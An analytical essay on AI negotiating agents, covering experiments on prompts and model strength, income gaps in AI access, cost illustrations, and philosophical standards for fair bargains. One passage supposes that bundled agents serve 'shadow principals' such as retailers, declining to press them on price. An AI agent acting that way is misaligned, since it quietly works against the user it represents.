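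In Imas's slides, participants' measured characteristics explain about 17% of the variation in outcomes. Embeddings of their prompts, which represent a text's meaning as a long list of numbers, explain 63%. These figures shouldn't be added, because a person's characteristics affect the result through what that person writes. Bronevetsky puts the share explained by all differences between participants, measured or not, at 73%. The rest would include chance variation in the model's replies. The 63% is convincing only if the researchers checked it on negotiations they hadn't used to fit the relationship, since a long list of numbers can also fit noise.

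Among the measured characteristics, demographic traits, behaviour in economic games and negotiating experience predicted outcomes most strongly. Gender predicted outcomes both when people negotiated and when their agents did, but in opposite directions. The agents did not know who had written their instructions, so the gender difference must have reached them through the prompts. Delegating to an AI agent can therefore hide a principal's identity from the other side, but that identity can still affect the price.

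Imas and colleagues use the term *machine fluency* for the ability to instruct an agent so that it serves one's goals, and found that it varied predictably with people's characteristics. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) describes a habit that could produce such differences. In transcripts of people using AI, fluent users kept refining the output until they had what they needed, while less fluent users accepted what they got. Unlimited practice negotiations, like those in the Camry experiment, would help fluent users most.

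According to the slides, better models also made little difference. This is consistent with the experiments in which the stronger model won, if Imas and colleagues gave the better model to both sides at once. The surplus was fixed at $4,000, so upgrading both sides could raise the average gain only by preventing failed negotiations. To measure how much a better model helps one principal, a test would have to leave the opponent with the old one.

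### Why instructions mattered so little in Project Deal

In Project Deal, requests for aggressive bargaining had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. That result does not necessarily conflict with the Camry experiment, because Anthropic compared people only by whether they had asked for aggression, while Imas and colleagues used the full content of each prompt. Two sellers may both ask for aggressive bargaining while only one gives an opening price and a rule for when to concede. If those details matter, as precise instructions about patience did in the supply contracts, whole prompts can explain much of the variation in outcomes even if aggressive sellers do no better on average than the rest.

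Project Deal's prompts came from short interviews with Claude, which may also have made them more alike than the instructions people would have written on their own. In the Camry experiment and the competition, people wrote the whole prompt and could see how it performed before submitting it.

The stakes probably explain less. Project Deal's participants could gain or lose several dollars on a single item, while a large improvement in the Camry experiment was worth about a dollar. But the Camry participants all had the same car and the same instruction to maximize surplus. Project Deal's items included a broken bicycle and a lab-grown ruby, and some owners wanted a pleasant exchange more than a high price. This variation makes any effect of the instructions harder to detect in Project Deal.

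These differences in measurement can't explain everything. Project Swap varied the instructions directly and also found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions did. Newer models may depend less on how a principal phrases a request. Bronevetsky reports an expectation that, as developers train agents specifically to negotiate, results will depend more on what the principal asks for and less on the wording.

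Equal access to general models would remove the kind of gap that separated Opus users from Haiku users in Project Deal, but not the gap between trained and untrained copies of Qwen3-30B or the differences between the people who instructed the Camry agents. Good prompts are the easiest of these advantages to share, because anyone can copy a checklist like NegoMate's, and a product that interviews its users could write prompts for people who would struggle to write their own. Users would still have to tell the agent what they would accept, such as the lowest price for a bicycle they are selling.

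## From single deals to a more unequal distribution

A person who sells a bicycle for $27 less than she could have got loses $27 once. Such losses would make incomes lastingly more unequal if the better agents went to people and firms that are already better off, the same people lost in deal after deal without noticing and correcting it, and competition didn't remove the gap. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the effect is weaker.

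### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed account of how unequal agents could produce unequal outcomes. It defines *agentic inequality* as differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal access to AI agents and differences in their quality and number.

Access, sometimes called availability, has two layers. First, an agent has to exist for the user, which depends on who sells it, where the law permits it and whether the user has the infrastructure to run it. Second, the user must be able to afford it, understand it and instruct it in a language it handles well. Access to a model doesn't guarantee access to an agent. A free chatbot can tell someone how to haggle over a car, but it may be unable to contact the dealer or close the deal.

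An agent's quality covers its reasoning and knowledge, speed, reliability, ability to use outside tools, and disposition. An agent can be strong in some of these and weak in others. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tool use to matter most for inequality. In bargaining, disposition may matter just as much, since Alibaba's flagship model was the toughest buyer and the softest seller in the supply contracts.

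Quantity is the number of agents a user can run at once. Running more agents can improve a buyer's outside option, because a buyer with fifty agents can collect fifty quotes and use the best one in every other negotiation. The benefit shrinks when the agents are very similar, because their results overlap more.

The term *digital divide* refers to unequal access to computers and the internet and unequal skill in using them. Sharp and colleagues argue that AI agents create a different kind of inequality, because a person with many agents is more like the manager of a workforce than the owner of a better tool, and because agents compete with each other directly. An agent can get a worse price simply because the other side has upgraded, whereas one household's fast internet connection does not slow down its neighbour's. Good lawyers have long had a similar advantage over bad ones, but a lawyer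 can't take on 10,000 cases at once, while an agent can be copied as many times as its owner can afford.

### Who can use which agent

*GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI was extending its newest generation of models to free users. However, GPT-6 includes several models. According to *ChatGPT ya está llevando GPT-6 gratis a todos* (OKDIARIO, 2026), the free plan and the budget plan, Go, received GPT-6 Luna. The more expensive plans received GPT-6 Sol, and the Pro reasoning option used GPT-6 Astra.

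In November, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 with GPT-6.2 for subscribers to Plus and higher plans but gave no date for Free and Go users. Atom Heart Magazine's *ChatGPT passa a GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 followed difficult instructions with several constraints 78.1% of the time, up from 62.5% for GPT-6. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* gives the example of comparing hotel offers by budget, location and other requirements. A buyer's delegate has to do something similar, although the tests didn't measure bargaining.

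The gap is wider for agents that can act. GPT-6.1 Terra can click through websites and fill in forms, but Online Tech Tips' *OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Terra model upgrade with improved speed and lower cost* (2026) says that in ChatGPT it works only in the Work and Codex tools, on paid plans. In Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, says OpenAI will probably always offer a free ChatGPT. He doesn't promise this for its eventual successor, a personal assistant that acts for its user and may cost too much to give away. Even paying customers can't use every model. OpenAI requires approval to use GPT-6 Cyber because of its hacking ability, though nothing suggests that it bargains better.

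Limits on free use have meanwhile loosened. In June, free users could send ten messages to ChatGPT's default model every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to a weaker model. By August, they could send unlimited text messages, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT*.

Richer people use AI more. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked about 5,000 American adults in March and April 2026 which AI services they had used in the past week.

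| Weekly users of | From households earning $100,000 or more | From households earning under $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79.8% | 6.4% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| ChatGPT | 60.3% | 17.2% |
| Google Gemini | 55.9% | 19.6% |
| Meta AI | 36.5% | 32.1% |
| *All US adults, for comparison* | *50%* | *24%* |

These figures imply that an adult in the higher income group is about 1.7 times as likely as one in the lower group to use ChatGPT in a given week, and about six times as likely to use Claude. The estimate for Claude is based on only 201 users, and the survey doesn't show which model people used or whether they let it buy anything. Even among high earners, 44% used no AI at all and only 6% used Claude, according to The Decoder's *Survey finds Claude's weekly active users in the US skew far wealthier*.

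Paying for AI is also more common at higher incomes. Consumer Edge's *AI Goes Mainstream as Adoption Doubles Yet the Income Spread Widens* uses card data to show that about 5% of people earning over $150,000 paid for an AI service in early 2026, compared with about 2.4% in the lowest income group. The gap grew from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points in a year. But the share of payers roughly doubled in every group, and the ratio of the richest group's rate to the poorest group's fell from about 2.3 to about 2.1. Inequality in paid access therefore rose in percentage points but fell slightly as a ratio. Bowley and Wadford (2026), in *Not quite mAInstream*, found that the typical customer's AI spending was growing fastest in households earning $75,000 to $125,000, another sign that paid AI is spreading beyond the richest.

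Card data leave out the AI access that employers provide. RAND's *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More and Encourage Their Children to Do the Same* (2026) found that the gap in AI use between the highest- and lowest-income parents widened from 15 to 21 percentage points in 15 months. By May 2026 the rates were 84% and 63%, according to EdexLive's *AI use among school students rises, but higher-income families are pulling ahead* (2026). RAND's researchers presume that white-collar jobs explain the difference. People who use AI at work may become better at instructing an agent at home, even if their employer restricts personal use of its account.

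The number of agents people can afford may be more unequal than the agents' quality. Qazinform's *How much do people spend on AI every month* reports that in August 2026 the top 1% of American consumers who paid for AI spent an average of $903 a month, while the median payer spent $25. The biggest spenders mostly wanted coding, content and automation tools, not help with purchases.

There is less data on firms, but Pactum's customers are mostly large companies, while few of the smaller British firms in Alibaba's survey used agentic AI regularly. Liang and Xu point out that automation lets a firm bargain with suppliers that would be too expensive to negotiate with one by one, which multiplies both gains and systematic errors across its contracts. A large firm with a badly chosen agent could therefore lose money on thousands of contracts at once.

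### Illustration: a 2% disadvantage over a year

No known study has measured how AI negotiators have changed the distribution of income across a population. Sharp and colleagues describe automated negotiation as still largely unmeasured, and the surveys of AI use do not record how much people paid for what their agents bought. Invented figures can at least illustrate how large the sums could be.

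Suppose three households have weak agents and overpay by 2% on everything they negotiate, which is roughly the largest overpayment by weak buyers in the consumer simulation. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so their negotiable spending also takes up more of it.

| Household income | Negotiable spending | Yearly loss at 2% | Loss as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $6,000 | $120 | 0.4% |
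| $80,000 | $12,000 | $240 | 0.3% |
| $250,000 | $25,000 | $500 | 0.2% |

The richest household loses the most money, but the poorest loses the largest share of its income. If only the poorest household has a weak agent, its $120 annual loss raises the ratio of the richest household's income to its own from 8.33 to 8.37. That change would be hard to detect in income statistics, but if the poorest household could save the $120 each year at 4% interest, it would have about $6,700 after 30 years.

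Salary negotiations would matter much more than purchases. An agent that negotiated a salary 2% too low would cost the poorest household $600 a year, and later percentage raises would start from the lower figure. The experiments mostly concern goods and supply contracts, so they provide little evidence about salaries. The 2% figure also excludes rare large mistakes, such as buying a phone for $400 over budget.

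When a household overpays a shop, the gain goes to the shop's owners, its staff, or other customers through lower prices. If it goes mainly to shareholders, who tend to be richer than the average customer, comparing only what households pay understates the effect on inequality.

This assumes that the same household loses every year. Luck matters less as deals accumulate. If a weak agent costs its principal $2.50 per deal and luck typically moves the price by $10 in either direction, luck usually affects a single deal more than the agent's weakness does. After 100 deals, the disadvantage is $250, but the typical swing from luck is only about $100 because good and bad luck partly cancel out.

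Some evidence suggests that the disadvantage persists. Imas and colleagues matched the agents in their used-car experiment with many counterparties, and the results still correlated with the characteristics of the people who wrote the prompts. Bad luck in opponents therefore doesn't fully explain why badly instructed agents did worse. The experiment doesn't show whether the people whose agents did badly would improve with months of practice, or whether their agents would also do badly when negotiating over something other than a car.

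*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, predicts that inequities in access will compound because agents perform high-value work continuously. Sharp and colleagues add that people with few other resources are likely to depend on their agents most, which exposes them more to an agent's faults. Model releases can both narrow and reopen the gap between free users and subscribers. Free users received a GPT-6 model about a month after paying customers did, so no single model gave subscribers a long lead, but by the end of November subscribers had GPT-6.2. Someone on the free plan can get a better agent every year and still negotiate against people whose agents are more capable.

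### Illustration: the token cost of one negotiation

Developers who build on OpenAI's models pay by the *token*, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Suppose an agent takes ten turns in a negotiation. On each turn it reads 4,000 tokens of instructions and earlier messages and writes 1,000 tokens, including its private reasoning. In total it reads 40,000 tokens and writes 10,000. The last column is for an agent that reasons at much greater length and writes 100,000 tokens in total.

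| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | Cost of the negotiation | Cost with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $0.72 | $4.32 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.18 | $1.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | $0.09 | $0.54 |

This example uses real prices but invented token counts. Choosing Astra over Terra costs 63 cents more. In Project Deal, the stronger model was worth roughly $2.50 per item to both buyers and sellers. Nobody has tested whether the gap between these newer models is similar, but if it is, the upgrade would pay for itself even on a $20 item. With long reasoning, Astra would cost $3.78 more than Terra, and the upgrade would lose money on the same item. On a $27,000 car, either cost is trivial compared with 2% of the price, which is $540.

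Price per use therefore seems unlikely to sustain a large gap by itself. A household that negotiated 20 times a year would spend $14.40 on Astra. But most households buy subscriptions rather than tokens, and ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. In the first illustration, the household with $6,000 of negotiable spending would save only $120 by removing its 2% disadvantage, which is less than the subscription costs. The household with $25,000 would save $500, which is more than the subscription costs. A flat fee can therefore leave richer people with better agents even when each negotiation costs less than a dollar.

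Many people may never make this calculation, because their agent will come bundled with another service. A consultant quoted by Michigan Public expects companies to include AI with subscriptions such as Amazon Prime or internet service. A bundled agent costs its user nothing extra, but it may also serve others. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call developers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals", because an agent may reflect their aims as well as its user's. A retailer's assistant might be a capable negotiator but still not press that retailer for a lower price.

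Firms also have advantages that could persist even if everyone had the same general model for free. A merchant can connect its agent to its stock levels, past sales and competitors' prices, while a shopper's agent may have only what she typed. Sharp and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which better data improve a firm's agents, better agents attract more customers, and more customers generate more data. A firm with many similar deals also recoups the cost of specialist training fastest.

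### When both sides upgrade

Stanford HAI suggests that people who delegate negotiations may need to bring the "best" agent. That is sound advice for one person, but part of the advantage disappears when everyone follows it. The table shows this for the supply contracts, listing each side's gain per contract from replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2, calculated from the average profits Liang and Xu reported.

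| | Opponent uses GPT-5-mini | Opponent uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's gain from upgrading | $154 | $247 |
| Buyer's gain from upgrading | $169 | $45 |

Each side gains by upgrading, whether or not the other does. But when both upgrade, their combined profit rises by only $102, and the buyer ends up worse off than if neither had upgraded.

Now suppose the upgrade costs the seller $100 per contract and the buyer $40. Both should still upgrade, because every gain in the table exceeds the cost, but together they spend $140 to create $102. They would be better off if neither upgraded, yet either would do worse by holding back alone. Economists call this an arms race. Tokens cost far too little to cause such waste on a contract of this size, but custom training, data and staff might cost enough, particularly if each firm has to keep improving its agent because its rivals do.

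When both sides use stronger models, how much of one side's advantage remains depends on the market. In Project Deal, the effects of a stronger seller and a stronger buyer nearly cancelled out. The effect on distribution depends most on the people who can't upgrade. In the supply contracts, a buyer who kept the weaker model lost money when the seller upgraded, and the buyer would have recovered less than half of that loss by upgrading too.

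### Losses that nobody notices

People usually replace a service they know is costing them money, but the user of a weak negotiator doesn't see the price a better agent would have got. Project Deal's survey was too small and indirect to show whether people notice the difference.

Even a careful customer would struggle to find a 2% disadvantage in her own records. If the prices of comparable purchases typically vary by 10% for other reasons, she would need about 200 purchases with each of two agents to distinguish the difference between them from chance. At 20 negotiated purchases a year, that would take 20 years. A retailer that closed 20,000 deals a year could run the same test in about a week.

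This weakens the pressure on companies to improve how consumers' agents bargain. Customers will notice if an assistant is slow, rude or expensive, so suppliers have reason to improve on those points, but they have less reason to pay for better bargaining if nobody leaves over it. Firms, by contrast, can measure results and switch suppliers. Their agents could therefore become better negotiators than consumers' agents, even if both began with the same models. Independent tests would help if people read the results and the tests resembled their purchases, because one organisation could run the 400 negotiations that no household can.

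### What could close the gap

Many purchases leave nothing to negotiate. If a shop charges everyone the listed price, customers with weak and strong agents get the same deal. Where prices vary, a buyer can go to another seller, and comparing ten quotes takes less skill than talking one seller down. *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes how limited time, attention and expertise restrict how widely consumers search, while agents can compare thousands of options and negotiate with several sellers.

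Competition between sellers doesn't automatically protect weak negotiators, though. Suppose shops must average $1,000 per laptop to cover their costs. Competition may hold the average there while buyers with strong agents pay $980 and the rest pay $1,020. The weak negotiators then subsidise the strong ones, and no shop makes an unusual profit. This pattern ends if another shop posts a price of $1,005 and the weak agents find it. A simple agent that reliably checks other shops may therefore be more useful to its user than a clever one that haggles with a single shop.

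Cheap models are also improving. Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so that others can run them without asking permission. These open models have tended to trail the best closed ones by months rather than years, so it is hard for any company to keep a general ability to itself for long. But Sharp and colleagues note that open weights shift the advantage to whoever has the computing power and engineers to use them well. They also suggest that a tier of good-enough agents may be viable for most basic uses. This is more plausible for searching than for bargaining, where a good-enough agent can still lose to a better one.

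Many people with a weak agent would otherwise not negotiate at all. Suppose that, before agents, a confident haggler gets 6% off a $1,000 laptop and pays $940, while someone who hates haggling pays the full $1,000. With agents, the first person still pays $940, and the second, whose agent is worse, gets 3% off and pays $970. The gap between the two buyers falls from $60 to $30, even though their agents are unequal. Shops might respond by raising their list prices, in which case anyone without an agent would pay for everyone else's discounts.

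Research on AI at work gives this hope some support. Sharp and colleagues cite several studies in which AI tools raised the productivity of less experienced staff the most. They doubt that the result carries over to agents that do the whole job, because the studies looked at people working with a tool. In *PieArena*, some agents matched or beat top business students, so a person who bargains badly could gain a great deal by delegating. That gain would come at the expense of the other party, whether another household or a shop.

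In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) accept the early evidence that weaker agents lose and say that the problem won't be easy to solve. But they think it is an open question whether this inequality is more troubling than existing kinds, particularly the power online platforms have over their users. An agent loyal to its user could challenge unfair charges, compare contract terms, and make it easier to leave a service. It could also give ordinary people the kind of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now provide mainly to the wealthy.

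The argument is persuasive about what agents could do, but it concerns the gap between users and platforms rather than the gap among users. A shopper with a mediocre agent might gain against Amazon while falling further behind a neighbour with a better one. She can gain only if platforms let her agent in. Pattison and colleagues describe platforms that block outside agents through their terms of service or by technical means, and Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over agent access. If platforms exclude independent agents and offer their own, users will bargain through an assistant owned by the company whose power it was supposed to limit.

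## When an unequal bargain is unfair

Someone who loses money to a better negotiator hasn't necessarily been treated unfairly. Suppose Leah buys a used bicycle from Omar. She would pay up to $80, and he would accept as little as $40. Bicycles like it usually sell for about $60 in their town, but nobody else is selling one this week. Two equally good agents would settle on $60. But Omar pays for a premium agent, while Leah, who earns much less, uses a free one. His agent gets $70 without lying. Leah still gains $10 from the sale, and Omar gains $30.

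Leah's complaint can be written as a short argument:

1. She paid $10 more because Omar's agent was better than hers.
2. Omar had the better agent because he had more money or better luck.
3. Differences in money and luck should not decide what people get from a deal.
4. So the price was unfair.

### The argument premise by premise

Leah could rarely prove the first premise, because luck, disposition or instructions might also explain the $10. But she can still complain about the pattern. If people with free agents pay more on average, each of them faces worse odds in every deal, even if nobody can tell which deals went worse because of the agent.

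The premise also doesn't specify what her price should be compared with. In the supply contracts that Liang and Xu studied, a buyer with the weaker model lost about twice as much when the deal was compared with one between two weaker agents as when it was compared with one between two stronger agents. "If the agents had been equal" can therefore mean two different prices, and the size of the complaint depends on which we choose.

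The second premise is true of some people and false of others. Income predicts who uses AI, but Sharp and colleagues point out that some people choose not to use agents, for ethical or practical reasons. Skill is harder to classify. Someone who writes good instructions may have worked at it, or may have picked it up in a well-paid office job. If a skill counts as luck whenever good fortune helped someone acquire it, the second premise is almost always true. But the third premise then implies that much ordinary haggling is unfair, because good fortune also helps people become patient and charming.

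Few people would accept the third premise in that form. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, defended a narrower one in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement*. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes his view that social institutions should not take advantage of native endowment, social position or luck "except in ways that benefit everyone, including the least favored". On this version, we can't call Leah's price unfair just because luck affected it. We also have to ask whether a market that allows unequal agents leaves people like her better off than other rules would. It might, if her free agent finds her bargains she would otherwise have missed. But Rawls measures the benefit against an equal division, so Leah's preference for a $70 bicycle over no bicycle isn't enough to show that the market is fair to her.

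Even if all three premises hold, they don't show that Omar wronged Leah. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. It describes Benjamin Ferguson's account, in which a person exploits someone only if he gains unfairly and believes, or should have believed, that his gain wrongs them. Ferguson adds the second condition because he thinks unfair transactions are so common that often neither side knows which of them gained too much. Omar knows only that his agent got $70, while a retailer that has tested its agent against free ones in thousands of sales knows much more and has less excuse.

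### What the main standards imply for the sale

Leah chose to use an agent, set its limit at $80 and was free to keep her money. Nobody deceived or threatened her. If that is enough to make a price fair, $70 is fair, and so is $79. But Leah agreed to a limit, not a price, and she didn't know how good either agent was. Whether her consent covers the result depends on how much a person must understand about a negotiation before handing it to an agent.

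Under *equal division*, each side should get half the surplus, so the fair price is $60. This standard is hard to apply, because outsiders don't know either side's limit, and it gives strange results when one side badly needs the goods. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the surplus, so by this standard she would be exploiting the seller. Aristotle proposed a proportional exchange instead, but it is unclear how to decide, for example, how many pairs of shoes are proportional to a house.

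The Nash bargaining solution, which some researchers use as a benchmark for AI agents, also gives $60 if every dollar matters equally to both sides. But suppose Leah is so short of money that the first few dollars she saves matter most. If the value of her gain rises with its square root, while Omar's rises dollar for dollar, the Nash solution maximizes the product of the two values by giving her a gain of $13.33, at a price of about $66.67. Leah pays more because a person who badly wants to save at least something is readier to settle for little, and the "fair" price reflects that weakness.

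Most people judge a new price against a *reference transaction*, such as the previous price or the usual market price, rather than calculating surpluses. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) documents this comparison in telephone surveys of Toronto and Vancouver residents about how firms set prices, rents and wages. Respondents thought customers were entitled to the reference terms and firms to their reference profit, so a firm could pass on higher costs but could not raise its profit simply by imposing a loss on customers. In the surveys, 82% said it was unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm, and 91% said it was unfair for a landlord to charge a tenant an extra $40 a month after learning that she had taken a job nearby and was unlikely to move.

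The landlord's case resembles that of a shop whose agent charges more to customers with weak agents, since both use a person's weakness to set that person's price. If $60 is the reference price and the seller's costs haven't changed, $70 looks unfair. People might judge Omar more leniently because he is a private seller of second-hand goods. Respondents objected to auctions of scarce dolls and jobs, but Kahneman and colleagues believe that people find it acceptable to charge the highest price a buyer will pay for goods with an active resale market, such as houses and paintings.

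A firm can also avoid seeming unfair by changing the price that customers compare theirs with. Among survey respondents, 71% thought it unfair for a dealer to add $200 to the list price of a popular car during a shortage, but only 42% thought it unfair to withdraw a $200 discount. Suppose a bicycle shop lists its bicycles at $70 and gives $10 off to customers whose agents bargain well. Leah would pay the list price and might not feel that she had lost anything, although everyone would pay the same as under a $60 list price with a $10 surcharge for customers whose agents bargain badly.

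Reference prices also change with experience. An experiment in *What Makes a Price Fair?* found that buyers used to high market prices are more likely to see high prices as fair. People who have overpaid for years through a weak agent may therefore come to see those prices as normal. Kahneman and colleagues do not claim that the public's rules are morally right. They write that a reference transaction serves as a standard because it is normal, "not necessarily because it is just".

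*The competitive price.* Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book *Exploitation* shaped much of the modern debate, compared the actual price with the price in a hypothetical competitive market. In that market, neither side takes special advantage of flaws in the other's decision-making or special weaknesses in its situation. John Locke argued similarly in 1661 that a merchant may sell corn at a high price in a town near famine if that is the going rate there. But if anchors usually sell for £100, he may not charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 because he knows the captain must pay. Leah's case is a smaller version of the captain's. She paid the extra $10 because of her own agent's weakness, not because of the general demand for bicycles, so if competition would produce a price of $60, she paid too much.

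One objection is that people can buy information and skill. Students pay universities for knowledge and then profit from it, so it isn't obvious why Omar shouldn't be allowed to profit from a good agent. A more general objection, known as the *non-worseness claim*, is that the sale can't be morally worse than no sale, because it benefits both Omar and Leah. Omar had every right to keep his bicycle, and Leah would have gained nothing if he had.

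Most philosophers who work on exploitation, including Wertheimer, reject this claim, and *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* treats it as only apparently plausible. One reason to doubt it is that being free to refuse a deal doesn't make someone free to deal on any terms. An employer who has no duty to hire anyone still acts wrongly by hiring women at lower pay than men. The claim also assumes that a deal harms nobody else, which is false if sellers raise list prices to pay for discounts to strong agents. It is still a useful practical warning, because a rule that made Omar keep his bicycle would leave Leah $10 worse off. Even philosophers who reject the claim disagree about what makes such deals wrong. Ferguson, in *Exploitation's Grounding Problem*, argues against the common view that sweatshops are wrong because their pay is unfair.

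*Threat advantage.* Another objection to bargaining outcomes is that they reward whoever would lose less if talks failed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, Richard Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem, in a 1954 lecture on fair division. In his example, Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet in neighbouring rooms, at the same hour each evening. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa later assigned numbers to the musicians' preferences.

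| Who plays | Value to Luke | Value to Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 2 |
| Only Luke | 7 | 3 |
| Only Matthew | 4 | 10 |
| Neither | 2 | 1 |

If they can't agree, both play. Let *x* be the fraction of evenings on which Luke plays alone, with Matthew playing alone on the rest. Compared with this constant noise, Luke gains 3 + 3*x* and Matthew gains 8 − 7*x*. The product of these gains is largest at *x* = 1/14, so the Nash solution gives Luke one evening in 14 and Matthew the other 13, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* report. This is partly because Matthew prefers noise to silence and Luke prefers the reverse. If failing to agree led to silence instead, the gains would be 2 + 3*x* and 9 − 7*x*, and Luke would get 13/42 of the evenings, or 31%, even though neither man would have become more deserving.

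Rawls rejected this way of dividing things. He held that political justice cannot be based on distribution to persons "according to their threat advantage", in the words Otsuka quotes, or according to their wealth or native endowments. This has limited implications for Leah, because Rawls was discussing the principles behind a society's main institutions, not the price of a bicycle, and because Omar's agent doesn't give him a better threat, since he keeps the same bicycle if the talks fail. But Omar's wealth did buy the skill that raised the price, so Rawls's principle does apply to the rules that determine who gets good agents.

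Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder judge a deal by whether the parties' basic needs are met. Leah can afford the extra $10, so on this view her complaint is weak. Critics reply that the view misses unfairness between rich people, as when one cheats another over a yacht. It may therefore be more useful for deciding which unfair deals are most urgent than for deciding which deals are unfair.

Nicholas Vrousalis argues that exploitation is wrong because it is *domination*, in which one person gets rich by using his power over another to make her comply. Omar has little power over Leah, because she can do without a bicycle. Richard Arneson objects that profiting from someone's need isn't wrong in itself. A shop does nothing wrong when it sells a hungry person a sandwich at an ordinary price, so wrongful exploitation seems to require an unfair price as well.

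### Changing the facts of the sale

The table shows how each standard applies to the $70 price. It also shows whether the answer changes if Leah is richer than Omar, if both could have used the better agent for free, if Leah chose a weaker agent to save money, if she couldn't know that her agent was weaker, or if the bicycle is a necessity.

| Standard | Is $70 fair? | Changes that could alter the answer |
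|---|---|---|
| Consent and procedure | Yes | Leah couldn't know; necessity |
| Equal division | No, $10 too high | Necessity, which makes $70 too low |
| Reference price | No, if $60 is the reference | None |
| Competitive price | No, if competition would give $60 | None |
| Rawls's test for institutions | Depends on how the rules affect the worst off | Leah is richer; free access |
| Sufficiency | Yes | Necessity |
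| No domination | Yes | Necessity |

If Leah were a surgeon and Omar a student, most of the standards would give the same answer as before, though many people would lose sympathy for her. Kuyumcuoğlu notes in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that Wertheimer's standard doesn't depend on how well off the parties are apart from the deal. Wealth also matters little in the public's rules. In the survey by Kahneman and colleagues, 75% accepted that a landlord whose costs had risen could raise the rent of a tenant on a fixed income, even though the tenant would have to move. Anyone whose objection disappears when the loser is rich is objecting to the gap between rich and poor, which taxes and benefits might reduce more directly than rules about bargaining.

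If the better agent was free to both, Leah can no longer complain that Omar's money bought him an advantage. On Hillel Steiner's account, a deal is exploitative only if an earlier injustice makes one side gain more and the other less. Free access removes the most obvious injustice of that kind, though Leah may still have lacked the education to use the agent well. If a fair deal splits the gain equally, her reasons for using the weaker agent make no difference, and $70 is still $10 too high.

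Suppose instead that she chose a cheaper agent to save money. Her choice now counts against her more directly. If strong agents had to go easy on weak ones, buyers could save on their agents and leave sellers to bear the cost. Economists call this *moral hazard*, which means that people take more risks because others will pay for the consequences. But being responsible for a choice doesn't make every consequence fair. Serena Olsaretti distinguishes the choices people are responsible for from the consequences they can fairly be made to bear. Losing $10 after saving 60 cents may be acceptable, but losing $400 because a cheap agent ignored its spending limit is harder to justify. A poor person who saves those 60 cents also may not have had much choice.

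If Leah can't know that her agent is weaker, her consent does less to justify the price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case for limited intervention when someone knows enough to accept only beneficial deals but doesn't know that better terms exist. Many users of AI agents are in that position. The domination standard is less helpful here because Vrousalis's dominator gets his way by making his power a reason for the other person to comply, and an advantage in skill can't be such a reason if the other person doesn't notice it.

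Now suppose the bicycle is Leah's only way to get to work, so she would pay up to $400. At $70 she gains $330 of the $360 surplus, and equal division would put the fair price at $220. As with the desert hiker, the standard that most clearly supported her original complaint now implies that she owes Omar another $150. Wertheimer's price stays at $60 because her personal need isn't part of general demand. The deal is unfair under the sufficiency standard if the price leaves her unable to buy food, and it may be unfair under the domination standard if Omar uses her dependence as leverage. Thomas Aquinas had a related worry that people who borrow out of necessity don't fully consent to the interest.

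A stronger agent is also more dangerous to people who badly need something, because they will pay more and it can extract more from them. If Omar's agent discovered that Leah would pay up to $400 and charged her $300, she would still gain $100 and so prefer the deal to none. I find a fixed outside price more convincing than an equal split in such cases, because it protects people most when they are most desperate.

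### Better lawyers and better agents

Societies let people hire better lawyers, brokers and financial advisers than their opponents have. Sharp and colleagues ask whether societies should also tolerate unequal agents, or whether the agents' scale and autonomy call for a stricter standard. Even with human experts, this tolerance has limits, since courts in many countries appoint lawyers for defendants who cannot pay. People also accept unequal representation partly because excellent lawyers are scarce. Agents are easy to copy, so scarcity is a weaker excuse for them, although computing power still costs money and developers need to recover what they spent.

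AI agents working at scale bring unequal representation into deals that were once too small to justify hiring a lawyer, such as buying a $60 bicycle. A shop's agent can use the same advantage against every customer, and Sharp and colleagues point out that existing law is poorly suited to disadvantages that build up gradually without a single, clearly defined wrong. Whether the build-up adds any unfairness depends on the standard of fairness. If consent makes each $70 sale fair, a hundred such sales are also fair. Rawls's test can give a different answer, because it considers how the rules affect people over their lives.

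Speed seems to matter less in itself. A deal made in two seconds is no less fair than the same deal made after two weeks of letters, unless the speed removes a chance to reconsider. A client can question a lawyer before signing, but someone who delegates to an AI may learn the price only after the sale. If the AI asks for approval before closing, the person regains that chance, but delegation becomes less convenient.

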